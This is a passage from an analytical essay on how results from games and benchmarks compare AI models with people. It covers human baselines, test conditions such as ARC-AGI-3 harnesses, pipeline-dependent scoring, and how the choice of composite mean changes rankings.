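The gap between the best and worst models was 5.6 chips on the eight hardest games, 1.7 times the 3.3-chip gap across all 50. The choice of games exaggerates this slightly, because the complexity score used to pick them has weights fitted to the models' own results and so favours games that separate the models. Picking eight games without looking at the results, based on how much the best move depends on later play, still gives a gap of 5.2 chips. Higher stakes explain about half of the increase, since the gap was only 1.35 times as wide after each game's payoffs were rescaled. Llama 3.3 alone accounts for most of the overall gap, which would be only about 1.3 chips without it. The hard games therefore separate strong models from weak ones, but the top six still overlap on them. It is unknown whether people would do better or worse relative to the models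 on such games.

The ranking predicted results in new games well. The correlation between predicted and actual strength was 0.96 on ten new betting games and 0.83 on ten generated games without betting. The researchers then built six quite different games, including a board game, a market and a negotiation, and the correlation with the combined results was 0.95 (0.66 to 0.88 for single games). It was still 0.90 after they controlled for the models' general ability as measured by users' votes, but with only ten models the interval is wide, from 0.34 to 1.

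These figures are much higher than the 0.16 between chess and poker. One likely reason is that the same software produced all the new games. Another is that the models in *GENSTRAT* range from very weak to very strong, which makes their order easier to predict. The result justifies using the ranking to choose between models for an unfamiliar game of this sort. It doesn't show that a person who placed between two models in a card game would also place between them in a negotiation.

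### Difficulty levels in a single-player game

Slay the Spire has no opponent to rate. In each run, the player builds a deck of cards while fighting a series of monsters, at one of several difficulty levels set by the game's designers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses these levels in its SpireClimb test, which it had published by October 2026. Chen (2026) reports in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* that frontier models won more than 90% of runs at the easiest level and up to 20% at the hardest.

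A difficulty level stays the same when new models arrive, which makes it good for tracking progress. But a 90% win rate could be ordinary or exceptional for people. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give human figures only for top players at the hardest setting, and every language model looks weak by that standard. The figures are estimated win rates of 85% in the original game and about 95% in its 2026 sequel.

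Typical players look much weaker still. *AlphaDefect* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares a system trained specifically for the sequel with runs that players of all skill levels uploaded to a public database. At the hardest setting, these players won between 11% and 20% of their runs, depending on the character. The next table combines the figures and adds another specialised program, the engine that *Amber Eye* (8e9f) tested with a single character in the original game.

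| Player, at the hardest setting | Original game | Sequel |
|---|---|---|
| Top human players (estimates) | 85% | about 95% |
| Amber Eye (specialised, one character) | 90% | – |
| AlphaDefect (specialised, with search) | – | 68–80% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 17% | 35% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | – |
| Uploaded human runs, all skill levels | – | 11–20% |

GPT-6 Astra won about twice as often as players did in the uploaded runs and about a third as often as top players. GPT-4.1 similarly fell between the human tiers in the wargame benchmark. The comparison for Astra is rough because it played an earlier version of the sequel, and people who upload runs at the hardest setting are presumably more committed than the average buyer. The database figures are also shares of runs rather than players, so frequent players count for more.

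The top-player estimate describes very few people. The database has 667 records of a player completing at least 20 runs with one character, and only 19 of those records (2.8%) have a win rate of 80% or more.

People can also serve as a reference for how much models learn from practice. Epoch AI's leaderboard for the board game Earthborne Rangers marks the average and best human scores. Ou found in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Judging whether that improvement was large required human participants who had also played repeatedly.

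### Human-written programs and a beginner's standard

In the real-time strategy game StarCraft, players gather resources, build an army and try to destroy the opponent's buildings. McPheeters (2026), in *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, gave nine language models one hour to write a program, or bot, that plays StarCraft. Each model did this five times. The finished bots played 18 games against each of 13 fixed opponents, ten of them established bots written by people and three simple demonstration bots.

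GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, yet it won only 7% of its games (about 19 of 270) against the three strongest human-written bots. An hour of Astra's work therefore falls far short of the best established programs, whose authors had no such time limit. This result is weak evidence of how Astra compares with a programmer given the same hour, and no evidence about human players, because McPheeters gives no results for people against these bots.

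An earlier version of the test used Elo ratings. McPheeters replaced them with win rates against a fixed set of opponents, so a model's score no longer depends on which other models take part, but it still depends on which opponents are chosen. A bot that won every game against the demonstration bots and lost all the others would score 23 out of 100. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored between 37 and 39. If they always beat the demonstration bots, they won only about a fifth of their games against the human-written ones. The models could practise against the same opponents during the hour, and how much a model practised against the seven strongest was the best predictor of its score. Part of the score may therefore reflect preparation for these particular bots.

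In *Brood War Bench*, a September 2026 test by Swerdlow, the models played StarCraft themselves. Swerdlow ran 171 matches, exactly enough for 19 systems to play each other once. Some systems were the same model at different levels of reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra at a very high effort setting won all 18 of its games. The chess rating formula could not give it a finite rating, because a higher rating always fits an unbroken series of wins better.

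Swerdlow nevertheless judged that no system played beyond beginner level, and he expected a beginner with one simple early attack to beat them all. No beginner tried, so this is one observer's opinion, but his observations support it. The systems often sent soldiers into battle one at a time instead of waiting for an army. Some lost units while still thinking, and one run of Grok 4.6 issued only six batches of commands in 43 minutes. A model can therefore have a perfect record against other models and still play very weakly by human standards.

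### Twenty games against a champion

Stratego is a board game in which each player commands 40 pieces whose ranks the opponent cannot see. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduces Ataraxos, a specialised system, not a language model, that learned the game by playing against itself. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who had been ranked first for more than 600 weeks.

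If Ataraxos and its opponent had been equally strong and the games independent, the chance of Ataraxos winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games would have been (16 + 1) / 2^16, or about 0.026%, so luck is a poor explanation for the result. The size of the advantage is less certain, since 15 wins out of 16 is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 70% to almost 100% of decisive games.

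The games were not fully independent, as Sokota and colleagues acknowledge, because Niemeijer could learn from one game to the next. This probably helped him, since he knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him and he had three weeks to look for weaknesses. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 per win and $50 per draw. This was a modest incentive, though his reputation was also at stake. AtaraxosAI published recordings of the games in *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, so other experts can judge how well he played.

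Calling Ataraxos superhuman also assumes that no other person would have done better against it. Stratego involves bluffing, so a lower-ranked player with a different style might have done better. Sokota and colleagues reduce this doubt with 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship, of which Ataraxos won 38. They also used the same techniques to build a system for a shorter version of Stratego. That system won four 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players.

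A large pool of rated players gives different evidence. DeepNash (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, 2022) reached the top three on the internet platform Gravon. That placed it above nearly everyone who played there, but according to Sokota and colleagues, the best human players remained stronger than AI systems until Ataraxos.

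A match against a champion is most informative when the champion loses. Ataraxos's victory implies that it would also beat ordinary players at Stratego, but it isn't evidence about other games or language models. If Niemeijer had won 15 games to one, Ataraxos might still have been better than almost everybody else, or worse than most club players. It is just as unclear where a language model ranks among people if it loses to Stardust, one of the strongest StarCraft bots, or falls short of the best Slay the Spire players. Only results from less skilled players can show that.

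## Did the people and the models take the same test?

Even if the human sample included players of every skill level, a comparison would be inconclusive if people and models took the test under different conditions. Those conditions can change results even when the rules stay the same. Practice with feedback made students far more likely to find the best choice in the two-player guessing game, and a more explicit goal changed which models did best in the battery simulation.

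### One game on a screen and in text

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models on a game with four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red half the time. The player presses one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the button that favours red. Up to three buttons are hidden in any round. Only the final answer earns points, so the player presses buttons only to gather evidence.

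The people played a graphical version of the game, and the models played a text version. Fifty people entered a one-hour live competition, and 46 of them completed 100 games each. The models, all from 2025 or earlier, played at least 1,400 games per setting. Eight reasoning models played at both low and high effort.

A perfect player finds the right button in 67.8% of games, and a player who guesses finds it in 25%. The researchers split each player's shortfall from perfect play into two parts. Sampling loss is the drop in success rate from pressing uninformative buttons, assuming perfect reasoning afterward. Inference loss is the further drop from drawing the wrong conclusion from the evidence. The table shows both in percentage points for people and four of the models. The last column subtracts both losses from 68, the researchers' rounded figure for perfect play.

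| Player | Sampling loss | Inference loss | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 7.9 | 11.4 | 48.7 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 4.1 | 1.2 | 62.7 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 7.3 | 15.6 | 45.1 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 6.4 | 1.9 | 59.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, low effort | 7.4 | 22.8 | 37.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, high effort | 4.6 | 2.2 | 61.2 |
| Grok 3 mini, low effort | 6.2 | 1.7 | 60.1 |
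| Grok 3 mini, high effort | 4.5 | 2.0 | 61.5 |

Raising the effort setting took GPT-5 mini from 12 points below people to 2 points above them, a lead small enough to be due to chance. Grok 3 mini scored about the same as people at both settings. Tests at low effort alone would have suggested that people beat most of these models easily.

People had little time and no equivalent of the models' reasoning-effort setting. A game has 8.5 presses on average plus a final answer, so 100 games in an hour leave less than four seconds per choice. At high effort, the open model GPT-OSS-20B produced roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens (word fragments) when sampling and 2,000 to 5,000 when deciding. A model could also reread every earlier result in its text. People lost most of their points at the final decision, where haste or a forgotten colour would hurt most. The models may therefore have beaten people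 at inference because they reasoned at length while people hurried, and the experiment had no slower human group for comparison.

People gathered evidence better than every model at every setting, and the difference was statistically significant for all but Gemini 2.5 Pro at high effort. But the test format may account for part of this lead. People could not press a hidden button on their screen, whereas a model could name one, or reply in the wrong format, and learn nothing that round. Guiomar and colleagues acknowledge this difference and do not compare people and models on invalid choices, but they do compare them on sampling loss, which wasted rounds increase.

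They repeated one analysis without the games that contained invalid presses, and high effort still reduced inference loss more than sampling loss, by 10.4 points against 3.9. This supports their account of what extended reasoning does for models, but it doesn't show how much of the gap between models and people would remain without those games. People also stayed closer than models to the best available button, especially when the most probable one was hidden, which is when the screen prevented them from wasting a press. Letting models retry after an invalid reply would help separate poor judgement from failure to follow the format.

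### When the opponent is a machine

People may also play differently when they believe they face a model. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* tested this with 72 students in April 2024. Each student played a three-player two-thirds guessing game against two other participants, and later against ChatGPT and Claude, for a prize of £3 each time. They learned no results until the end. The mean guess fell from 29 against people to 23 against models, and the number of students choosing 0 rose from 3 to 11 (4.2% to 15.3%).

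Six of those 11 explained that the models could reason their way to 0. Four expected the models to cooperate so that everyone would share the prize. Both models had named 50. The students still won despite their mistake, because any number below 50 beats two opponents who name 50. With guesses of 0, 50 and 50, for example, the target is 22.2, which is closer to 0. Winning therefore didn't show that a student had judged the models correctly.

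The round against models always came after the rounds against people, so some students may have understood the game better by then. In three of the four sessions, the matching game against people came fourth or fifth in a series of six, which left less room for learning between the two. Among the 54 students in those sessions, the difference in mean guesses shrank to 4.1 points (*p* = 0.153), and guesses of zero rose from 3 against people to 9 against models (*p* = 0.066). The instructions also described the models as "advanced", which may have suggested deep reasoning. Students' beliefs about their opponents could plausibly have changed their guesses, but the experiment doesn't cleanly separate this effect from practice.

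*Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) found hardly any adjustment in a Colonel Blotto game, in which two players divide limited resources among several battlefields. In this version, each player distributed 100 campaign trips over nine states and won every state they visited more often than their opponent. The player who took more states won the match. Every strategy played every other strategy once.

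Dagaev and colleagues held three tournaments in autumn 2025. The first had only human strategies, the second added one from each of several language models, and the third had 207 from people and 207 from models. People entered their strategies for all three on a single form, without seeing any results. The most common human plan, which sent more than 11 trips to each of exactly five states, made up 54.6% of entries in the first tournament, 50.2% in the second and 48.3% in the third. The researchers infer that people treated models much like human competitors.

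These percentages describe the group, so changes by individuals could have cancelled out. Some people clearly submitted the same entry again, or nearly the same one. The allocation that won the first two tournaments came fourth in the third with the same nine numbers. Comparing each person's three entries would show how common such repetition was.

The two experiments may not conflict. In a guessing game, anyone who thinks the opponents reason deeply knows to guess lower. In Colonel Blotto, that belief doesn't point to a particular move, because every allocation loses to some other allocation. The student experiment also replaced both opponents with models, whereas models supplied only about a tenth of the entries in the second tournament (apparently 23 of 230, judging by the published percentages). Reusing nine numbers is also easier than inventing nine new ones for a chance to win a popular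 science book. People may well expect models to play differently but change their own play only when that expectation suggests an obvious better move.

People took all of the top ten places in every tournament, but they had the advantage of time. They could think about their entries until a deadline, which the organisers extended by 13 days, while each model strategy came from a single prompt. That prompt, however, gave the expected number of opponents, which the human form did not.

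Humans' average advantage also depends on which models took part. In the third tournament, 414 strategies shared 85,491 points, one for each match. The published model averages account for about 36,317 of those points, or 175 per model strategy, which leaves 238 per human strategy. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, GPT-5 and o3 averaged between 268 and 294, all above the human average. Many small or older models lowered the models' overall average.

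### What a human score of 100% means

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player must discover by playing. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 458 members of the public tried the games at a test centre in San Francisco, with one attempt at each game they saw and the same prior information as the AI systems.

The score compares the number of actions that a model needs with the number that people needed. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets the human reference separately for each level, at the median among first-time players who completed it. With an even number of players, the slower of the middle two counts. The score for a completed level is then

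level score = (human actions / model's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

A model that takes twice as many actions as the reference on a level scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so level 6 counts six times as much as level 1. An unfinished level scores zero, and the game score cannot exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight. The final score is the average over all games.

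Squaring makes low scores hard to interpret. Frontier models scored below 1% when *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the test in March, but a model that finished every level using ten times as many actions as the human reference would have scored only 1%. At the other end, a model reaches the cap with about 7% fewer actions than the reference (1/√1.15 ≈ 0.93), and using even fewer earns nothing extra.

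The reference is also based on successful players, but most attempts failed. ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people solved each one. On the 25 public games, people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. In the game sp80, only two of 12 players finished. The median player completed two of the six levels, which limits that player's game score to (1 + 2) / 21, or 14%. Under the published rule, the reference for the last level, which carries 29% of the game's weight, is the action count of the slower of the two finishers.

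The forum user momom2 objects in *momom2's Shortform* that the metric guarantees high human scores and is almost a binary test of whether a model matches people. The first objection is largely right, because the human score of 100% is set by definition and is not the average person's result. But later models have scored at many points between 0 and 100%, so the metric has not turned out to be nearly binary.

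ARC Prize originally used the second-best player on each level as its human reference, with a cap of 100%, which made the score sensitive to one lucky run. It later switched to the median player and a cap of 115%. This raised overall scores by only 0.5 percentage points, but the effect on a single level can be much larger. If the second-best player took 20 actions and the median player took 30, the score of a model that took 40 would rise from 25% to 56%.

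Payment may have affected the human reference as well. Participants received about $130 per session and $5 for each game they solved, so they had a financial reason to finish games but not to limit their actions. People who knew that every action counted might have used fewer.

### The same model in two harnesses

The choice of harness has had a larger effect than any of these scoring details. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. A second harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations (compaction). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

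| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Effort changed the score by up to 45 points in the standard harness but by only about 3 in the adapter. Presumably, a model that loses its earlier reasoning has to keep reconstructing it from its notes, and more effort helps with that. But more effort doesn't always help, since the result was worse at low effort than with none.

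The gap persisted in the next version. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% in November 2026. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes ARC Prize's scores for GPT-6.2 Astra as 100% with the setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can badly distort the apparent rate of progress. The results list shows 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, but the first score comes from the standard harness and the second evidently does not. In the standard harness, the score rose to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

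The harness can also reverse the order of two models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what happened when the company preserved GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and switched on compaction. The score reached 38.3%, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports, which put it ahead of the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 had achieved. With its official 7.8%, it was far behind. (Going from 7.8% to 38.3% would be nearly a fivefold increase, so the "tripling" probably refers to a different set of games.)

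The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* draws too strong a conclusion from such gaps, because the adapter preserves the model's own reasoning and doesn't solve any games. Other harnesses provide tools that do some of the work. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model execute code, and it wrote maze solvers, planners and small software libraries for individual games. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, because the human participants had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad.

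### How the same answers get different scores

The scoring software can change the comparison even after the people and the models have answered. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity tests with ten models. Like strategy tests, these use prompts, reply limits and automatic scoring.

On one multiple-choice test, Google's Gemma-4 scored 45.7% when software extracted the answer from its written reply, and 86.6% when the software checked which option the model rated most probable. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 fell from 85.9% to 59.2% with the same change, so it led Gemma-4 by 40 points under the first method and trailed it by 27 under the second. Such large swings are unusual, and the median difference among the eight affected models was only 2.8 points. But a reader who sees only one published score can't tell how much it depends on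 the scoring method.

Only the first method, scoring written replies, has a human equivalent, since nobody can read off the probabilities that a person assigns to each option. Comparing a human baseline with a probability score therefore means comparing the answers people gave with the answers a model might have given. When written replies are scored, the software may fail to recognise a model's correct answer if its format is unexpected, which rarely happens with people who click a button or fill in a form.

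How unreadable replies are scored can matter even more. On another test in the audit, the software could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers. Both were correct, so the model scored 100% if unreadable answers were excluded and 0.2% if they were counted as wrong.

Berriche and colleagues then standardised the prompts, reply limits and scoring as far as each test allowed. Nine of the ten models moved by at least three ranks on at least one test. Their standard procedure uses one fixed language model to extract and judge answers, which makes scoring consistent but doesn't remove any bias that model has. Grader bias is also a concern in the wargame benchmark, where the grader came from the same model family as one of the models being tested.

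### Are identical conditions fair?

Testing people and models under identical conditions, as Burnell and colleagues call for, would remove many of these differences but can also put one side at a disadvantage. People who had to play the four-button game by reading lines of text and typing letters would probably be slower and make more slips, so their lower scores would be a poor measure of how they weigh evidence. Researchers could instead give each side the same information in a form it can use, and let each side keep what it has learned.

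ARC-AGI-3 supports this view. People playing it remember their reasoning from one move to the next, whereas a model in the standard harness keeps only its notes. The Provider Adapter is closer to the human test in this respect, although OpenAI's version suits only OpenAI's models. The comparison with people depends on which setup is used. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human reference on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize concluded that it had surpassed human parity. Its result of 62.7% in the standard harness would not support that conclusion.

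ARC Prize nevertheless keeps the standard harness because it believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions, and because it wants to compare companies consistently. If deciding what to write down is part of the ability being tested, the adapter makes the test easier. If the need to write things down is an artefact of how the software calls the model, the standard harness understates what the model can do. People choosing a system will usually care more about the second possibility, since they can turn on the adapter's features.

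It is also unclear how far to go in giving people and models the same opportunities. If models may keep their reasoning because people do, people could ask for the notes that models get, and a company could argue that running code is as natural for its model as visualising a maze is for a person. François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, told The Decoder that using different settings for each company creates "a potential parity issue", but that he accepts this if the settings and costs are clearly reported.

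ARC Prize could narrow the disagreement by interrupting human players after every few moves and having a new person continue from the written notes alone. If these teams also needed many more actions, much of the 30-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores would reflect a handicap that people also have when they can't remember the game.

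## How does a composite score change who comes out ahead?

Even when people and models take the same test under fair conditions, the way researchers combine each participant's category scores into one number can determine who scores higher overall.

In an invented example, Model A scores 80 out of 100 at predicting an opponent and 20 at coordinating a coalition, while Model B scores 40 and 50. Neither model is better at both, so their overall ranking depends on how much each ability counts.

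### From the arithmetic mean to the minimum

The most common composite is the weighted arithmetic mean:

composite = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here *n* is the number of categories, x₁ is the score in the first category and w₁ is that category's weight. The weights add up to 1. With equal weights, A scores 50 and B scores 45. If *w* is the weight of prediction, A scores 20 + 60*w* and B scores 50 − 10*w*, so A leads when *w* is above 3/7, or about 43%.

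With an arithmetic mean, a gain on one skill fully offsets an equal loss on another. If A lost another ten points at coordination and gained ten at prediction, its composite would still be 50. That makes sense when the results add up, as with separate questions worth one point each, but not when a plan fails if any part of it fails.

The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the *n*th root:

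geometric mean = (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n)

With the geometric mean, A gets √(80 × 20) = 40 and B gets √(40 × 50) = 44.7, so B leads. Doubling one score makes up for halving another, but nothing makes up for a score of 0, which reduces the whole composite to 0. The minimum counts only the weakest category, so higher scores elsewhere can't compensate for it, and B leads by 40 to 20.

All three belong to one family, the power means:

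power mean = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + xₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The number *p* controls how much a high score can make up for a low one. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean, and as *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean. At −1 the formula gives the harmonic mean, which is 32 for A and 44.4 for B. As *p* falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. A leads B only if *p* is above about 0.49.

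### Dividing by a human score

Researchers who want to express results relative to people often divide each category score by the human score and average the ratios:

relative composite = (x₁/h₁ + x₂/h₂ + … + xₙ/hₙ) / n

Here h₁ is the human baseline in the first category. Suppose a group of people scores 40 in both categories. A's ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, and B's are 1 and 1.25, which average 1.125, so A leads. If the researchers instead recruit a group that scores 80 at prediction and 25 at coordination, A's average falls to 0.9 and B's rises to 1.25. B now leads, although neither model's answers have changed.

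The order changes because dividing by the human score h implicitly weights each category in proportion to 1/h, so the category in which people did worst counts most. With the second group, coordination makes up 76% of the total weight. In this example, A leads whenever the human coordination score is more than three quarters of the human prediction score.

The relative composite can also mislead readers about how the models compare with people. B averages 45 points across the two categories and the second group averages 52.5, but B's relative composite of 1.25 makes it look 25% better than that group.

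The geometric mean keeps the models in the same order under both baselines. With the first group, the geometric means of the ratios are 1 for A and 1.118 for B. With the second, they are 0.894 and 1. B is 11.8% ahead each time because the geometric mean of the ratios equals the geometric mean of the model's scores divided by that of the people's scores, and this divisor is the same for every model. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, made this point for computer benchmarks. They warned that the arithmetic mean of normalised results leads to mistaken conclusions, and recommended the geometric mean instead.

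The choice of human baseline affects how the models compare with people, but not how they rank against each other. Model B beats the first human group but only ties with the second, because the second group has a higher geometric mean.

Consistency also doesn't prove that ranking by geometric mean gives the right winner. Suppose one computer finishes two jobs in 1 and 100 seconds, and another takes 10 seconds for each. Their geometric means are equal, yet the first computer takes about five times as long in total. The winner can also change when researchers count wrong answers instead of right ones. If A's scores are 80% and 20% correct and B's are 40% and 50%, B has the higher geometric mean, 44.7% to 40%. But A's error rates are 20% and 80%, with a geometric mean of 40%, while B's are 60% and 50%, with a geometric mean of 54.8%. A therefore leads when errors are counted. The arithmetic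 mean puts A first either way.

### Composites that depend on the other participants

Allen and McDonald's battery-company composite uses min-max scaling, which sets the worst result in each category to 0 and the best to 1. If only A and B take the test and each leads in one of the two categories, each gets a 1 and a 0, so they tie with an average of 0.5.

The average rank ignores the size of the gaps between scores. *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (2023) defines a participant's rank in a category as 1, plus the number of participants who did better, plus half the number who tied with it. The composite is the average of these ranks, and lower is better. A and B tie again, each with an average rank of 1.5.

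Adding a third participant breaks both ties. With model C, which scores 60 and 10, A leads under both methods. With model D instead, which scores 30 and 35, B leads under both. The added model finishes last in each case, so a researcher could choose the winner by deciding which weak model to include. Fixed limits for the scaling, such as 0 and 100, would prevent this.

| Method | Model A | Model B | Leader | Compensation | Depends on who else took the test |
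|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 50 | 45 | A | Full | No |
| Geometric mean | 40 | 44.7 | B | Partial | No |
| Harmonic mean | 32 | 44.4 | B | Weak | No |
| Minimum | 20 | 40 | B | None | No |
| Mean ratio to people scoring 40 and 40 | 1.25 | 1.125 | A | Full | On the people |
| Mean ratio to people scoring 80 and 25 | 0.9 | 1.25 | B | Full | On the people |
| Min-max mean, with C | 0.625 | 0.5 | A | Full | Yes |
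| Min-max mean, with D | 0.5 | 0.6 | B | Full | Yes |
| Average rank, with C | 1.5 | 2 | A | By places only | Yes |
| Average rank, with D | 2 | 1.5 | B | By places only | Yes |

*Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (Nissim, Croce and colleagues, 2025) compares two of these methods using results from CALAMITA, a project that tested four open models on 22 sets of tasks. The paper averages the scores for each ability directly, and again after min-max scaling each task. The two rankings were often similar for the stronger models but diverged on machine translation.

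Scaling changes how much a point on each translation metric counts. From English to Italian, the models' scores ranged from 28.53 to 41.59 on BLEU, which compares wording, but only from 85.56 to 88.95 on COMET, which compares meaning. Min-max scaling converts both ranges to 0–1, so one COMET point counts almost four times as much as one BLEU point. That is reasonable if a COMET point represents a larger improvement, but COMET points would get the same extra weight if the narrow range were mostly noise.

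### A dispute over general intelligence

A dispute over measuring artificial general intelligence (AGI) also concerns how much a high score in one area should make up for a low score in another. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides human cognition into ten domains, each weighted 10%. The table shows its estimates for two models as percentages of the full mark in each domain.

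| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| Arithmetic mean | 27 | 57 |

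In his reply, Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an arithmetic mean lets excellent mathematics make up for a missing memory. He argues that human abilities depend on one another, so a severe weakness in one limits the rest. His alternative averages the power means over all values of *p* from −1 to 1:

coherence score = ½ ∫ (power mean) d*p*, from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1

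GPT-5 falls from 58% to 24% and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%. (Fourati starts from 58% for GPT-5, one point more than the sum in the table.)

Fourati's stricter measure lowers both models' scores but makes progress look faster in relative terms. GPT-5 scores about twice as high as GPT-4 on the arithmetic mean and more than three times as high on Fourati's measure. Its lead in points, however, shrinks from about 30 to 17.

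Most of the difference between 58% and 24% comes from the single zero for memory storage. A true zero would make every power mean with *p* at or below 0 equal to zero, so Fourati replaces it with a floor of 0.000001. Nothing about the model determines which floor is right, but the choice affects the result. With the scores in the table expressed as fractions of 1, GPT-5's geometric mean is about 15% with this floor. It would be 39% with a floor of 0.01 and 8% with a floor of 0.000000001.

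Fourati also considers a hypothetical successor that scores 30% for memory storage and is otherwise identical to GPT-5. Its arithmetic mean would rise by only 3 points, but a recalculation puts its coherence score at about 55%, more than twice GPT-5's. The coherence score therefore depends heavily on whether testers find no memory or a little. The harness may affect what they find, because some systems store notes and retrieve them later. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long contexts and external search as workarounds that hide a weakness, but another tester might give credit for them.

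Fourati supports his measure by comparing it with GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of visual puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. Those results are closer to his 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because percentages from different tests are not on a common scale. His appendix lists two mathematics tests on which GPT-5.1 scored 94% and 1%, so a critic could find a test to match almost any composite score.

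The two sides' scores differ more than their views do. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts and warn that a system with a score of 90% and no memory storage would be functionally impaired. Fourati's measure would give about 38% to a system with nine perfect domains and one zero. Hendrycks and colleagues also acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable and recommend reporting the whole profile. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) treats their definition as a requirement for parity in every domain, which no average below 100% can establish. Since no domain can score above 100%, a composite of 100% requires a perfect score in every domain, so the choice of mean matters only below that.

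The composite gives little weight to the abilities that matter most for strategy. Each domain score is a weighted mean of scores on narrower abilities. Planning makes up a tenth of the on-the-spot reasoning score, which is a tenth of the composite, so planning contributes 1% of the total. Understanding other people's mental states contributes 2%. A model that lost both abilities entirely would drop at most three points.

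### How much real rankings change

Fourati's appendix, which lists the scores of four models from 2025 on 17 benchmarks, also contains a case like that of models A and B. GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2 to 56.5) but a lower geometric mean (39.7 to 42.3). The reversal depends on one test of reading computer screens, where GPT-5.1 scored 3.5 and Claude scored 36.2. Without that test, GPT-5.1 leads on both means.

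The geometric mean also magnifies small differences between low scores. On the hardest mathematics test, GPT-5.1 scored 1.0 and Claude scored 1.6. A few lucky answers could produce that 0.6-point difference, but it affects the geometric mean as much as an increase from 50 to 80 on another test would.

Even a plain average over all questions weights categories, because each category counts in proportion to its number of questions. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) introduces BenchHub, a collection of 839,000 questions from 54 benchmarks, labelled by subject and skill. Benchmarks with similar names can have very different mixes of subjects. The English version of MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, leans towards the humanities and social sciences, while 76.1% of the questions in the Korean version are about science, technology, engineering and mathematics. A model that does worse on the Korean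 version may therefore be weaker at those subjects rather than at Korean.

BenchHub tested 15 open models and found that 31 of the 105 possible pairs (29.5%) changed order between Science and Art & Sports. Some of these reversals probably reflect chance, since closely matched models can easily swap places on a different set of questions. But models with similar totals also differed in ability within subjects. Among pairs within 5 points of each other overall, the median gap in the total was 1.24 points, while the average gap per subject had a median of 4.70 points. The mix of questions also affected which model a user would pick for a legal chatbot, since a different model ranked first on questions chosen for that purpose than on a general mix.

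Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a measure called HARMONY to show whether a total represents the parts of a benchmark. They sort the questions into *k* groups according to how similarly a model responds to them, and then calculate

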